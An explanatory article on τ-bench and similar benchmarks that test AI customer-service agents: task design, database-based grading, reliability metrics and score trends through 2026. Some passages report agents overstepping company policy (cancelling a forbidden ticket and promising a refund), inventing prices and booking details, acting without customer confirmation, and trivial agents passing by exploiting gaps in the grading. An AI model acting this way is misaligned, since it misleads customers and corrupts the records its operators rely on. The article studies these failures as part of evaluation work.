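# τ-bench and other multi-turn tests of AI agents at professional tasks: what success rates below 50% show about reliability

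## What multi-turn professional benchmarks test, and where the "below 50%" result comes from

τ-bench, also written tau-bench, is a test of how well AI systems do customer-service work. It is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that people can compare different systems on the same work. In each task a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, deals with one customer over a whole conversation. It has to find out what the customer wants, look up and change records in a company's database, and keep to the company's written rules.

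Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service AI, released τ-bench in June 2024. They reported that the best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks and often failed tasks it had completed on another attempt. Other groups have since built similar tests for banking, insurance, IT support and sales records. These tests are "multi-turn" because the customer and the system exchange several messages, and "professional" because the tasks imitate a paid job. It is still open to argument how well their scores measure reliability, meaning whether the system would do the job properly every time.

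### The traveller with a basic economy ticket

The main example in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the test, is an airline passenger who has a ticket in basic economy, the cheapest class, and wants a different flight. The airline's rules do not allow the change.

The system that serves the passenger is an agent, a language model that calls tools and sends messages until the task ends. It can access the airline's database only through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program. In each call, the agent names a tool, such as the one that fetches a reservation, and supplies the information the tool needs, such as the reservation number. Some tools only read the records, while others, called write actions, change them by booking or canceling a flight, adding bags, or issuing a travel certificate as compensation.

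The policy is the airline's rulebook in plain English, and the agent has it in its instructions from the start. It covers rules such as which payment methods a customer may combine and how many free bags each class of member gets. The software enforces some of these rules. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile. But the flight-change tool does not check the basic economy rule, and the policy includes a warning about this. If the agent just does what the passenger asks, it gets no error message, the passenger gets the new flight, and the airline's records are wrong.

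A competent agent would ask for the passenger's user ID and reservation number, look up the booking, see that the ticket is basic economy and refuse the change. It could then check whether the passenger can cancel instead. The policy allows this within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the passenger bought insurance that covers the reason. If one of these conditions holds, the agent can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, but it must list the details and wait for an explicit "yes" before it changes anything. Otherwise, it must refuse the cancellation too.

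A second language model (GPT-4 in the original test) plays the passenger, following instructions the agent never sees. For another of the airline tasks, Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for a customer named Mia Li, who wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, no earlier than 11 a.m., and pay with two travel certificates. She gives details only when the agent asks about them. The agent, GPT-4o, first offered direct flights at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and only then did the simulated customer say that both were too early. The agent searched again and found an evening connection through Atlanta for $255. It explained that the rules allow one certificate per booking, used the $250 one and charged the remaining $5 to a credit card. When a conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result, and this attempt passed.

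### What earlier tests left out

By 2024, several well-known benchmarks already tested agents: SWE-bench on repairing faults in real software projects, WebArena on carrying out tasks on websites, and AgentBench on a mixture of settings. According to *τ-Bench*, Sierra's post announcing the new benchmark, all three are limited because a person gives the agent everything it needs at the start and the agent then works alone. Yao and colleagues make the same point about tests that concentrate on tool calls, such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ToolBench. Tests of this kind don't penalize an agent for never asking a question.

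The agent also had no company rules to consult. Without such rules, the right action is usually whatever the user asked for, so a test cannot distinguish an agent that understands its job from one that simply does what users ask. The traveller's case can reveal the difference because granting the request would be wrong.

Earlier tests of dialogue systems did include conversations, but of a more restricted kind. Some used recorded conversations, in which the system's replies cannot change what the customer says next. Others used simulated customers that followed hand-written rules, or real people recruited through crowdsourcing platforms. A language model playing the customer can respond freely to whatever the agent says, and researchers can run the same task repeatedly, with the customer's wording varying slightly while the request stays the same.

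That last property is relevant to another complaint in Sierra's post, that the older benchmarks typically report average performance and don't measure reliability. The description is fair, but this is hardly a fault in tests built for another purpose. A programmer who gets a working repair after three failed attempts can discard the failures, while a customer whose booking the agent has wrongly cancelled still has to deal with the mistake.

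### Sierra and its three demands

Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn, Pedram Razavi and Karthik Narasimhan wrote the paper at Sierra. It came out on 17 June 2024, according to Sierra's research page, *τ-Bench* (2024). A revised version appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

The τ-bench paper lists three requirements for an agent that a company could use to serve customers. The agent must interact with people and software over many turns, gathering information gradually. It must follow company-specific rules that it could not guess from general knowledge. And it must behave consistently across "millions of interactions", so that customers with the same request get the same outcome however they word it.

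Two runs on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page show why the third demand is separate from the second. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids because the ticket was bought more than 24 hours earlier and without insurance. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had the 24-hour rule in its instructions in both runs. In one run it looked up the reservation, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund, while in the other it cited the rule and refused.

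To put these demands into a test, Yao and colleagues invented two companies, a shop and an airline, whose data and rules were easy to make up from common sense. They kept both simpler than real companies and left medicine, tax and law for more capable future agents. The "professional" work in τ-bench is therefore front-line customer service at a simplified company, and agents that scored low in 2024 did not do so for lack of specialist knowledge.

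Sierra also had something to gain from the finding that plain language models fail as agents, because it sells the systems built around them. Bret Taylor, formerly chief executive of Salesforce, and Clay Bavor, formerly of Google, founded the company to sell customer-facing agents to large businesses. By November 2026, when it published the funding announcement *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Sierra had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and was raising money at a valuation of $30 billion. It charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem, rather than for usage. In the 2024 launch post, Sierra concluded that agents made from a language model and little else perform poorly and that companies need "more sophisticated agent architectures". The post also described Sierra's own agents, which have additional models to supervise them, but gave no τ-bench score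 for them.

This is a reason to check the result, which others can do because Sierra released the tasks and code with the paper. AI companies with no stake in Sierra's product quickly adopted the test. A later post by Sierra names Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which began reporting its own τ-bench results in late 2024.

### "Fewer than half the tasks"

τ-bench (2024) claims in its abstract that even the best agents of the day, "like gpt-4o", "succeed on <50% of the tasks" and are "quite inconsistent". The evidence for inconsistency is a pass^8 score below 25% on the retail tasks. Pass^8 is the chance that eight separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks.

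The first figure, "<50% of the tasks", comes from averaging two domains. GPT-4o, the best of twelve models, had a success rate of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues gave the two domains equal weight, which produces an average of 48.2%. But there are 115 retail tasks and only 50 airline tasks, so counting every task equally gives about 53%. The phrase "<50% of the tasks" is therefore slightly wrong if read literally, while Sierra's launch post accurately describes an average success rate below 50% "across the two domains". The difference matters little in practice, since no company would be content with an agent that mishandles 47% of its customers' requests either, but it does show that the 50% line has no special meaning. The paper gives no score for human staff on the same tasks, so the result can't be compared with a professional standard.

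The claim is also narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. It concerns models available in the spring of 2024, run in a very simple harness (the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and limits). Each model received the policy and a list of tools and decided at every step whether to call a tool or answer the customer. The τ-bench paper presents the low scores as a reason to build better agents, and it leaves open how much a more elaborate harness or further training on the domain would raise them.

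The claim lost some of these qualifications as it was repeated. Three days after the release, SiliconANGLE wrote in the headline of *AI startup Sierra’s new benchmark shows most LLMs fail* (2024) that language models fail at "more complex tasks", whereas Sierra had written "even relatively simple tasks". In the ICLR version of *τ-bench* (2025), Yao, Shinn and colleagues changed "quite inconsistent" to "terribly inconsistent" but kept the same figures. When Sierra looked back on the benchmark's first year, it attributed the result to agents "based on GPT-4" and gave the 25% figure without mentioning that it came only from the retail tasks.

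Leading models now pass most of the original tasks. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter ranked GPT-5.1 first on the airline set, the harder of the two in 2024, with a score of 80.0%. Newer tests of the same kind remain hard. At the start of December 2026, the best result on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, which covers customer service at a fictional bank, was 51.3%.

### What would count as evidence of reliability

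A success rate is an average, so agents that behave very differently can have the same one. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One completes the same six tasks out of ten every time and never completes the other four, while the other completes each task six times in ten. A company that knew this could give the first agent the kinds of request it handles and leave the rest to staff, but it couldn't safely give the second agent any kind of request.

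Scores on the original tasks show how quickly the average has risen since 2024, but it takes repeated trials to tell these two agents apart. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 507 business workflows with written policies. Its success rate was 66.5% on single attempts, but 47.5% when all twenty attempts at a task had to succeed. To learn why agents fail, researchers use controlled comparisons, changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. For instance, they might delete the policy from the agent's instructions. If the score hardly changes, the agent was probably relying on common sense rather than the rules.

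A failed task is not always the agent's fault. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 have known faults in the grading or the description, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on the airline test. Audits of the tasks address such faults, but the simulated customer is a separate source of error. OpenRouter reports that the model playing the customer sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished, or reveals its hidden instructions. Even without these errors, a simulated customer may be easier or harder to serve than a real person, and only comparisons with real people can settle that.

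Harder tests guard against the possibility that models have outgrown the old tasks, but their designers choose the level of difficulty. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, October 2026), a test of business tasks, found success rates between 64% and 84% for sixteen systems, well above the best result on the banking tasks. A score near 50% therefore reflects the choice of tasks as well as the quality of the agent.

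Evidence from real use is the most relevant to a company. The tasks described in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) approximate real use by following patterns in real, anonymised interactions with AI. Observing agents at work is more direct, but grading is much harder because a live service has no set of correct records to compare with. Companies often have another language model judge the conversation instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such a judge on airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench, which does have correct records. The judge's verdicts matched the benchmark's own grading only 56.2% of the time.

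## How a τ-bench task is run and graded

All the tasks in a τ-bench domain share one database, one set of tools and one policy. Each task adds hidden instructions for the simulated customer, and an answer key that lists the correct changes to the records and any facts the agent must tell the customer.

### The database, the tools and the rules

Yao and colleagues give these sizes for the two domains:

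| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Customers | 500 | 500 |
| Other records | 50 products, 1,000 orders | 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Write tools | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

The retail write tools cancel or modify unshipped orders, return or exchange delivered ones, and change addresses. Most of the other tools look up information, such as a customer's ID from a name and zip code. Every tool is a short Python program that gives the same result for the same request and records.

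The shop's software, like the airline's, enforces some of the rules. The retail policy allows an exchange only if the order's status is "delivered", and the exchange tool checks this. If an agent tries to exchange any other order, the tool leaves the records unchanged and the agent can try something else.

The airline's baggage rule, like its ban on changing basic economy tickets, has no such check. The number of free bags depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for and enter that number in the booking tool. The program catches a mistake only at the end, when it compares the reservation with the correct one.

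The final records don't show whether the agent followed some of its rules. The retail agent, like the airline agent, must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes anything. It must also confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID, and it must not make up information. The tools don't enforce these rules. For example, the tool for returning goods takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, so an agent can fill these in correctly without having confirmed the customer's identity or received a "yes".

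### The conversation

The script describes who the customer is, what they want and which options they prefer. The customer opens with a request, and the agent then makes one move at a time, either a tool call or a message. After a tool call, the agent receives the records or an error and moves again. After a message, the customer model generates a reply based on the conversation so far. Its input doesn't include the tool calls, so its only information about the order or booking comes from the script and the agent's messages.

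Yao and colleagues model each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The task's state has two parts, s_db for the database and s_user for the customer. The customer part includes the script and the conversation so far. The agent cannot see either part in full, so it has to query the database with tools and ask the customer questions. A task usually requires both.

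A tool call has a fixed effect on the database, but a language model generates the customer's messages with some randomness. Yao and colleagues set the customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1.0 and the agent's to 0, the least random setting. The customer's wording therefore varies from one attempt to the next.

The customer ends the conversation by writing a stop marker, and grading follows immediately. Yao and colleagues limit the agent to 30 actions per task, counting both tool calls and messages.

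The simulated customer can send the stop marker too early. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran τ-bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer and found that it sometimes put the marker in the same message as its "yes" to a change the agent had proposed. The conversation then ends before the agent can make the change. If the policy forbade the change, the attempt passes by accident. If the change was correct, the agent fails for not making it, even though it had no chance to.

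### The reward

The grade is a number called the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1, so the reward is 1 only if both are 1. The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one produced by the write actions in the task's answer key. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text that the answer key requires. Some tasks require no text, so their reward depends only on the database.

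*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the database comparison as a comparison of hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of a table. If one item number is wrong, the codes differ and the attempt fails. An agent that handles four of a customer's five requests therefore gets the same score, 0, as an agent that handles none.

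The program checks the messages more crudely, by searching for an exact string of characters, such as "54.04", anywhere in what the agent wrote to the customer. The agent fails if it rounds the amount to $54, but it can word the sentence badly and still pass if the number is right.

### Mei Davis's order

The worked example in the τ-bench paper features a retail customer named Mei Davis. According to her script, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. In the script, she is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

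All three items belong to one delivered order, and the policy allows only one return or exchange per order. After a return, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the exchange tool no longer accepts it. Mei therefore has to choose between returning the bottle and exchanging the other two items, and the agent has to calculate how much each option would save her. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 back. The cheapest pet bed costs $180.93 instead of $195.11, and the cheapest chair $471.82 instead of $499.28, so the exchange would save her $14.18 + $27.46 = $41.64.

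The return saves more, so the correct database records the bottle's return and the refund to Mei's credit card, with no other changes. The agent's messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64". The answer key that Mishra and colleagues reproduce lists seven tool calls: one to find Mei's ID, one to read her profile, two to read her orders, two to look up the products and one to return the bottle. Only the last call changes the database, so an agent that reads more or fewer records can still pass.

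An agent can fail by making the wrong change. Suppose it tells Mei both amounts but exchanges the bed and the chair. The exchange tool accepts the call because the order is still "delivered", but afterward the agent can no longer return the bottle. The agent has given Mei the right information (r_output = 1), but the records are wrong (r_action = 0), so the reward is 0.

The agent can also fail by changing nothing. If it quotes both amounts and then transfers Mei to a human colleague, the database still lists the order as delivered, and r_action is again 0. The policy allows transfers only for requests the agent can't handle, and it could have handled this one.

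A third failure occurred in a conversation that Mishra and colleagues recorded, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The agent told Mei that it could do the return and the exchange. When she asked how much she would save on each item, it quoted $14.18 for the bed and $27.46 for the chair, and she agreed to everything. The agent returned the bottle, but got an error when it tried the exchange. It offered to transfer her to a human, and she declined. The agent took eleven actions in total.

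The final database in this run was correct only because the agent happened to call the return tool first. But the agent never mentioned $54.04 or added up the two savings, so r_output was 0 and the attempt failed. The zero seems to me a fair verdict on the service, because nobody told Mei that she had to choose, even though the agent did answer the question she asked.

Mishra and colleagues label the attempted exchange a policy violation and write, incorrectly, that any violation brings a reward of zero. The tool rejected the exchange, so the records didn't change, and the same conversation would have passed if the agent had mentioned the two amounts.

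### Writing tasks with only one correct outcome

This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, and Mei's script is carefully written to ensure that. She asks for the "cheapest" versions, so only one exchange is possible and the saving is a fixed amount. She mentions both requests together, so the agent has the return request before it can carry out the exchange. Her preference for the larger saving determines which request the agent should carry out. Her sadness and her debts affect only how she talks.

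Yao and colleagues built each domain in three stages. They first designed the databases, tools and policies by hand. GPT-4 then wrote code to generate the customers, orders and flights, and the researchers fixed small bugs in it. Finally, they wrote the tasks, which took the most checking. They drafted a script for each one, had an agent based on GPT-4-turbo attempt the task, read the conversation and rewrote anything ambiguous.

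A typical ambiguity is a script that doesn't specify a payment method. The customer may then choose a credit card in one attempt and a gift card in the next. The two attempts leave the database in different states, so the program fails at least one of them even if the agent did nothing wrong. The researchers repeated the cycle until they were sure that no ambiguities remained. They could also copy the agent's tool calls into the answer key and correct them, which was easier than writing the key from scratch.

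The τ-bench researchers ran GPT-4-turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and inspected every task that it never or rarely passed. A very low success rate can mean that the task is hard, that the answer key is wrong, or that the script misleads the customer. The check missed some faults. When the researchers later examined 40 failed GPT-4o attempts at retail tasks, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the scripts, which they then fixed. The paper mentions the repeated GPT-4-turbo runs only for retail, and Princeton HAL has since listed faults in almost half of the airline tasks.

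Yao and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the scripts with one model, GPT-4-turbo, may have biased the tasks. That model might have had an advantage because the researchers removed the misunderstandings it ran into, but it still scored lower than GPT-4o in both domains. They also note that the customer doesn't know the company's policy and may approve a mistake. In one retail task, the customer wants a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer accepted it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers do this too, and that agents should be able to cope.

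### What this way of grading makes possible

The alternative in 2024 was to have people read the conversations, with customers judging whether the agent had solved their problem and experts judging whether it had followed the rules. This is slow, and two readers may disagree. Yao and colleagues instead had people do the work once, when writing the tasks, so that a program could grade every later attempt. A retail conversation between GPT-4o and the simulated customer cost about $0.61 in model fees, and grading it required no model or human judge.

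Automatic grading matters most when researchers want many attempts at the same task. *Divergent Paths* (October 2026), a study of how agents' attempts succeed or fail, had three models each make 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench. That produced 30,000 conversations, far too many for experts to read. The study still used the original grading method, based on the final database and the required communications.

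The grading program also gives the same result whoever runs it, because nobody has to judge whether an answer was good enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this as a reason for using τ-bench to study reliability. If an agent passes a task one day and fails it the next, inconsistent grading can't be the explanation.

The agent can ask for the name before or after the order number, look up records in any sequence and write in any style. A test that compared each message with a reference answer would penalise these harmless differences.

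### What the final records leave out

The main limitation, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, is that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a good attempt but isn't sufficient, because the agent "might issue the return without explicit user confirmation". In Mei's case, an agent could quote the two amounts, return the bottle without waiting for her answer, and still pass, despite breaking one of the policy's central rules. Yao and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a language model to check whether the agent followed such rules.

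The grading has a larger gap in tasks where the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, which is above the highest airline score in the τ-bench paper, GPT-4o's 35.2%.

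The refusal tasks still catch agents that give customers whatever they ask for. GPT-4o completed some bookings, which a silent agent can't do, so it must have failed some of the tasks that a silent agent passes. In most of those tasks, the only way to fail is to change records that should have stayed the same. But a pass is weak evidence that the agent understood the rule, because it may have become confused and given up rather than looked up the booking and correctly refused. The silent agent would also look perfectly consistent in repeated trials, since it passes the same 19 airline tasks every time.

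The 40-run check could not have revealed this problem, because looking at tasks with low success rates finds cases where good agents fail. The silent agent reveals cases where a useless agent passes. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers report the score of such a trivial agent, so that readers can interpret other agents' success rates.

The required text gives only partial protection. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that sent the customer all the data it had, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The required text in some answer keys is as short as "4", which appears in almost any long message. Matching characters also ignores negation, so "you will not get $54.04 back" would count as telling Mei the amount.

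Cao and colleagues tried to measure how often real agents pass despite bad conduct. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, then had GPT-5 check whether the agent in each conversation had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successful attempts failed at least one of these checks.

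| Retail success rate | Original grading | After excluding flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral-Large-3 ranks above Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original grading but below it under the stricter grading. Mistral-Large-3 often invented prices, confirmation numbers or flight details. The database can still be correct after such a conversation, even though the customer was given false information.

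These percentages aren't rates of serious harm, because the stricter grading fails an attempt for any violation, whether the agent misstates a rule in passing or carries out a forbidden change. The flags look fairly dependable. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline attempts that the reviewing model had flagged and agreed with the flag in about 94% of them. In some of the rest, the model had flagged a harmless choice of words, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". This check covered only flagged attempts, so it doesn't show how many violations the model missed.

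The database comparison can also be too strict. Cao and colleagues found tasks with a legitimate alternative that the answer key did not include, so a reasonable change to the records counted as a failure.

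## Scores on the original tasks, from 2024 to 2026

Yao and colleagues ran each of their twelve models at least three times on every task. GPT-4o scored 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline, which average below 50% only if the two domains count equally. Within months, the researchers listed it at 60.4% in retail and 42.0% in airline on the project's code page, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Code and Data for Tau-Bench*. Those scores average 51.2% with equal weighting. The default simulated customer on that page was GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and the researchers had recently rewritten the benchmark's code. The 6.8-point gain in airline, between three and four tasks out of 50, may therefore have little to do with the agent.

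The best model on the same page was the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.2% in retail and 46.0% in airline. It ran in the same kind of simple tool-calling harness as GPT-4o. From then on, the best models scored below 50% only in the airline domain.

### From 46% to about 80% in airline

Progress in 2025 was modest at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Princeton HAL's April 2025 leaderboard, *TAU-bench Retail*, with 72.2%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 71.3% and GPT-4.5 with 70.4%. Those scores correspond to 83, 82 and 81 of 115 tasks, so each model completed just one more task than the next. GPT-4o scored 62.6%, close to its result a year earlier.

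On the companion leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, the best score is 56%, shared by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, at its high reasoning setting. Two models from August 2025 scored lower, Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% and GPT-5 at 48%. Running the 50 tasks cost about $180 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $11 with o4-mini. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the scores don't reliably rank the leading models.

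In June 2025 Sierra's researchers released τ²-bench, which revised the two original domains and added telecom, where the customer can also use tools. Telecom was the hardest of the three at first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan report in *MUA-RL* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38.9% in telecom, compared with 70.2% in retail and 53.0% in airline. They also used GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer.

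Reported scores had risen by the spring of 2026. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) states that frontier models "routinely break 80%" on single attempts in airline, retail and telecom. Sierra doesn't name the models or harness behind this claim, and independent results only partly agree with it.

Telecom scores are far above 80%. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 lead with 99.1% each, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%. Two of the three are "Flash" models, a label companies usually give to their smaller, cheaper versions.

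On the airline tasks, GPT-5.1 has the highest score of the 141 entries in OpenRouter's November 2026 table, at 80.0%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the customer. Another 38 entries score at least 75%. In a copy of OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* from earlier in 2026, the order reveals little about the models. Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% at $0.92 per task, and Ling 3.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese group inclusionAI, scored 79.3% at about $0.03 per task.

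Such different models all score just under 80%, so they probably share some of the remaining failures because of the tasks, the grading or the simulated customer. OpenRouter is more optimistic about the test and writes that "there is still headroom", since top models fail about one task in five. Models have scored higher in other set-ups. In *Rufus-Air*, an Amazon report on training an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured 86.0% in airline and 86.4% in retail for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

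Some testers have stopped using these domains to rank models. Princeton HAL has paused its leaderboards to focus on measuring reliability. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with the τ³-bench banking domain in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, because harder tasks "better separate frontier models". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index, and none is a τ-bench domain. OpenRouter still runs the airline tasks, but mainly to check whether companies serving the same model deliver the same quality.

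### How much of the rise comes from changes to the test

GPT-4o offers a rough check, because people kept testing it while the benchmark changed around it:

| GPT-4o's success rate | Simulated customer | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| Ecosyste.ms' copy, late 2024 | GPT-4o (default) | 60.4% | 42.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025, original tasks | GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 45.5% |
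| Zhao and colleagues, 2025, τ²-bench tasks | GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 46.9% |

The airline score rose by 11.7 points, about a quarter of the difference between GPT-4o's 35.2% in 2024 and GPT-5.1's 80.0% in 2026. Some of the rise may be due to a better agent rather than the test, since Zhao and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Yao and colleagues tested an earlier one in the spring. Still, the comparison shows that 2024 and 2026 scores can differ by several points without any improvement in the agent.

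The simulated customer can make a much larger difference. Chang and colleagues ran the same agents, changing only the model that played the customer. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 57.0% on the retail tasks with one customer and 80.7% with another. That gap of 23.7 points is almost as large as the difference between GPT-4o's retail score in 2024 and the best one they report two years later. Stronger customer models could have raised scores over time by following their scripts and answering questions correctly, which gives the agent a fair chance. But a customer could also raise scores by being unrealistically helpful, and it's impossible to tell which happened from the score alone.

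The tasks have changed as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, succeeded on 51.6% of attempts at the 50 original airline tasks and 67.7% at the 26 without known faults, according to Princeton HAL's two *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages. It therefore passed only about 34% of attempts at the other 24 tasks. An agent that passed all 26 sound tasks and failed the rest would score 52% on the full set, so the 56% ceiling of 2025 looks less like a limit of the models. The best agent in Princeton HAL's tests scored 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the smaller one.

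Removing tasks can also make the test easier, so correcting errors may not account for all of the increase in the score. Sierra repaired tasks instead of removing them. According to the website of Barres, the τ²-bench paper's first author, τ³-bench came out on 18 March 2026 with fixes contributed by its users. A score described only as "airline" may therefore refer to the original 50 tasks, the revised ones in τ²-bench, the repaired ones in τ³-bench or Princeton's 26.

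Scores can also vary with the harness. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a harness for small models that run on a user's own computer, compares three harnesses on the 164 retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. All three used Qwen3.5 4B, a very small open model from Alibaba, with the same customer, tools and policies. The success rates were 75.6%, 69.5% and 56.1%, a range of nearly 20 points, but each figure reflects both the harness and the adapter that connects it to the benchmark. *Mingbird* warns that its scores aren't comparable with published leaderboards because a different model played the customer.

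On the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, o4-mini at its high setting appears twice, with scores of 56% and 18%. Princeton HAL combines repeated runs of the same agent into one entry, so the two results presumably come from different harnesses. GPT-5 also has scores of both 48% and 30%. Testers also set different limits on the length of a conversation. Yao and colleagues allowed the agent 30 actions, while OpenRouter stops a run after 200 steps.

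Lists that collect scores from many sources tend to hide these differences. Steel.dev, a website that compiles benchmark results, ranks Alibaba's published score of 68.4% for its Qwen3.5 397B model alongside scores from Sierra and Google, which came from different set-ups. OpenRouter's airline score for that Qwen model is 79.5%. Steel.dev doesn't state which domains Alibaba's figure covers, so the gap doesn't show that either score is wrong.

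When Sierra launched a public leaderboard, it also complained in *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* that companies rarely share their prompts, inference settings or computing budgets along with their scores. Entries on the leaderboard link to the experiment's data and code, and Sierra marks an entry as verified only if it includes the complete conversations. This lets readers see what a tester did, but verified scores from different set-ups still measure different things.

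### Why the models themselves improved

Comparisons are safest when one tester runs old and new models on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* did this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using a single tool-calling harness and only the 26 sound airline tasks. The newer models are substantially more accurate, so changes to the test can't account for the whole rise in scores. For example, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2* page gives 60.3% for that OpenAI model without the "xhigh" setting, and its *GPT-5.5* page gives 79.5% for the later model.

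One likely cause is that, since late 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length in writing before they act, which should help an agent check a request against several rules. Merely asking an older model to do this didn't help much. On the airline tasks, the late-2024 code page lists GPT-4o at 36.5% with Act, where the model writes its tool calls as plain text, and at 32.5% with ReAct, which adds a written thought before each action. With the ordinary tool-calling harness, GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

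Models trained to reason do better, but more reasoning doesn't always raise the score. o4-mini's best airline result on the Princeton leaderboard rose from 36% at the low reasoning setting to 56% at the high one, a difference of ten tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result was 56% without the high setting and 52% with it. That setting allowed Claude only 4,096 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so this was a weak test of longer reasoning. By contrast, GPT-5.2 gained 7.4 points from "xhigh" on the sound tasks, but that is only about two tasks out of 26.

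There is stronger evidence for the effect of training on similar work. Chang and colleagues compared three open models that different groups had trained from the same starting point, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and ran all three in the same harness:

| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 80.7% | 77.0% | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 75.7% | 76.0% | 40.8% |
| Rufus-Air | 85.3% | 84.0% | 93.0% |

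GLM-4.5-Air and Rufus-Air started from the same model, so the 60-point gap between their telecom scores must come from the later training. Amazon's team first trained Rufus-Air on about nine million examples, almost 40% of which showed general tool use. One of the public datasets the team used, AReaL-tau2-data, is named after the benchmark. The team searched the examples for text copied from the τ²-bench tasks and found none, but it acknowledges that such a search can miss some leakage. The team later trained the model as an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. That stage alone raised the retail score from 74.0% to 83.8%.

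Zhao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to τ-bench more directly. Their agent was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and GPT-4o played the customer. They first trained the agent on about 2,000 example conversations from other settings so that it could use tools competently, then had it practise on the original benchmark's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

For each task, the agent made eight attempts. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the agent mention particular facts, because they found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools. The training then compared each attempt with the others at the same task:

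A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Here r is the attempt's reward, and A determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages what the agent did. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. The agent therefore learns most from tasks that it sometimes completes.

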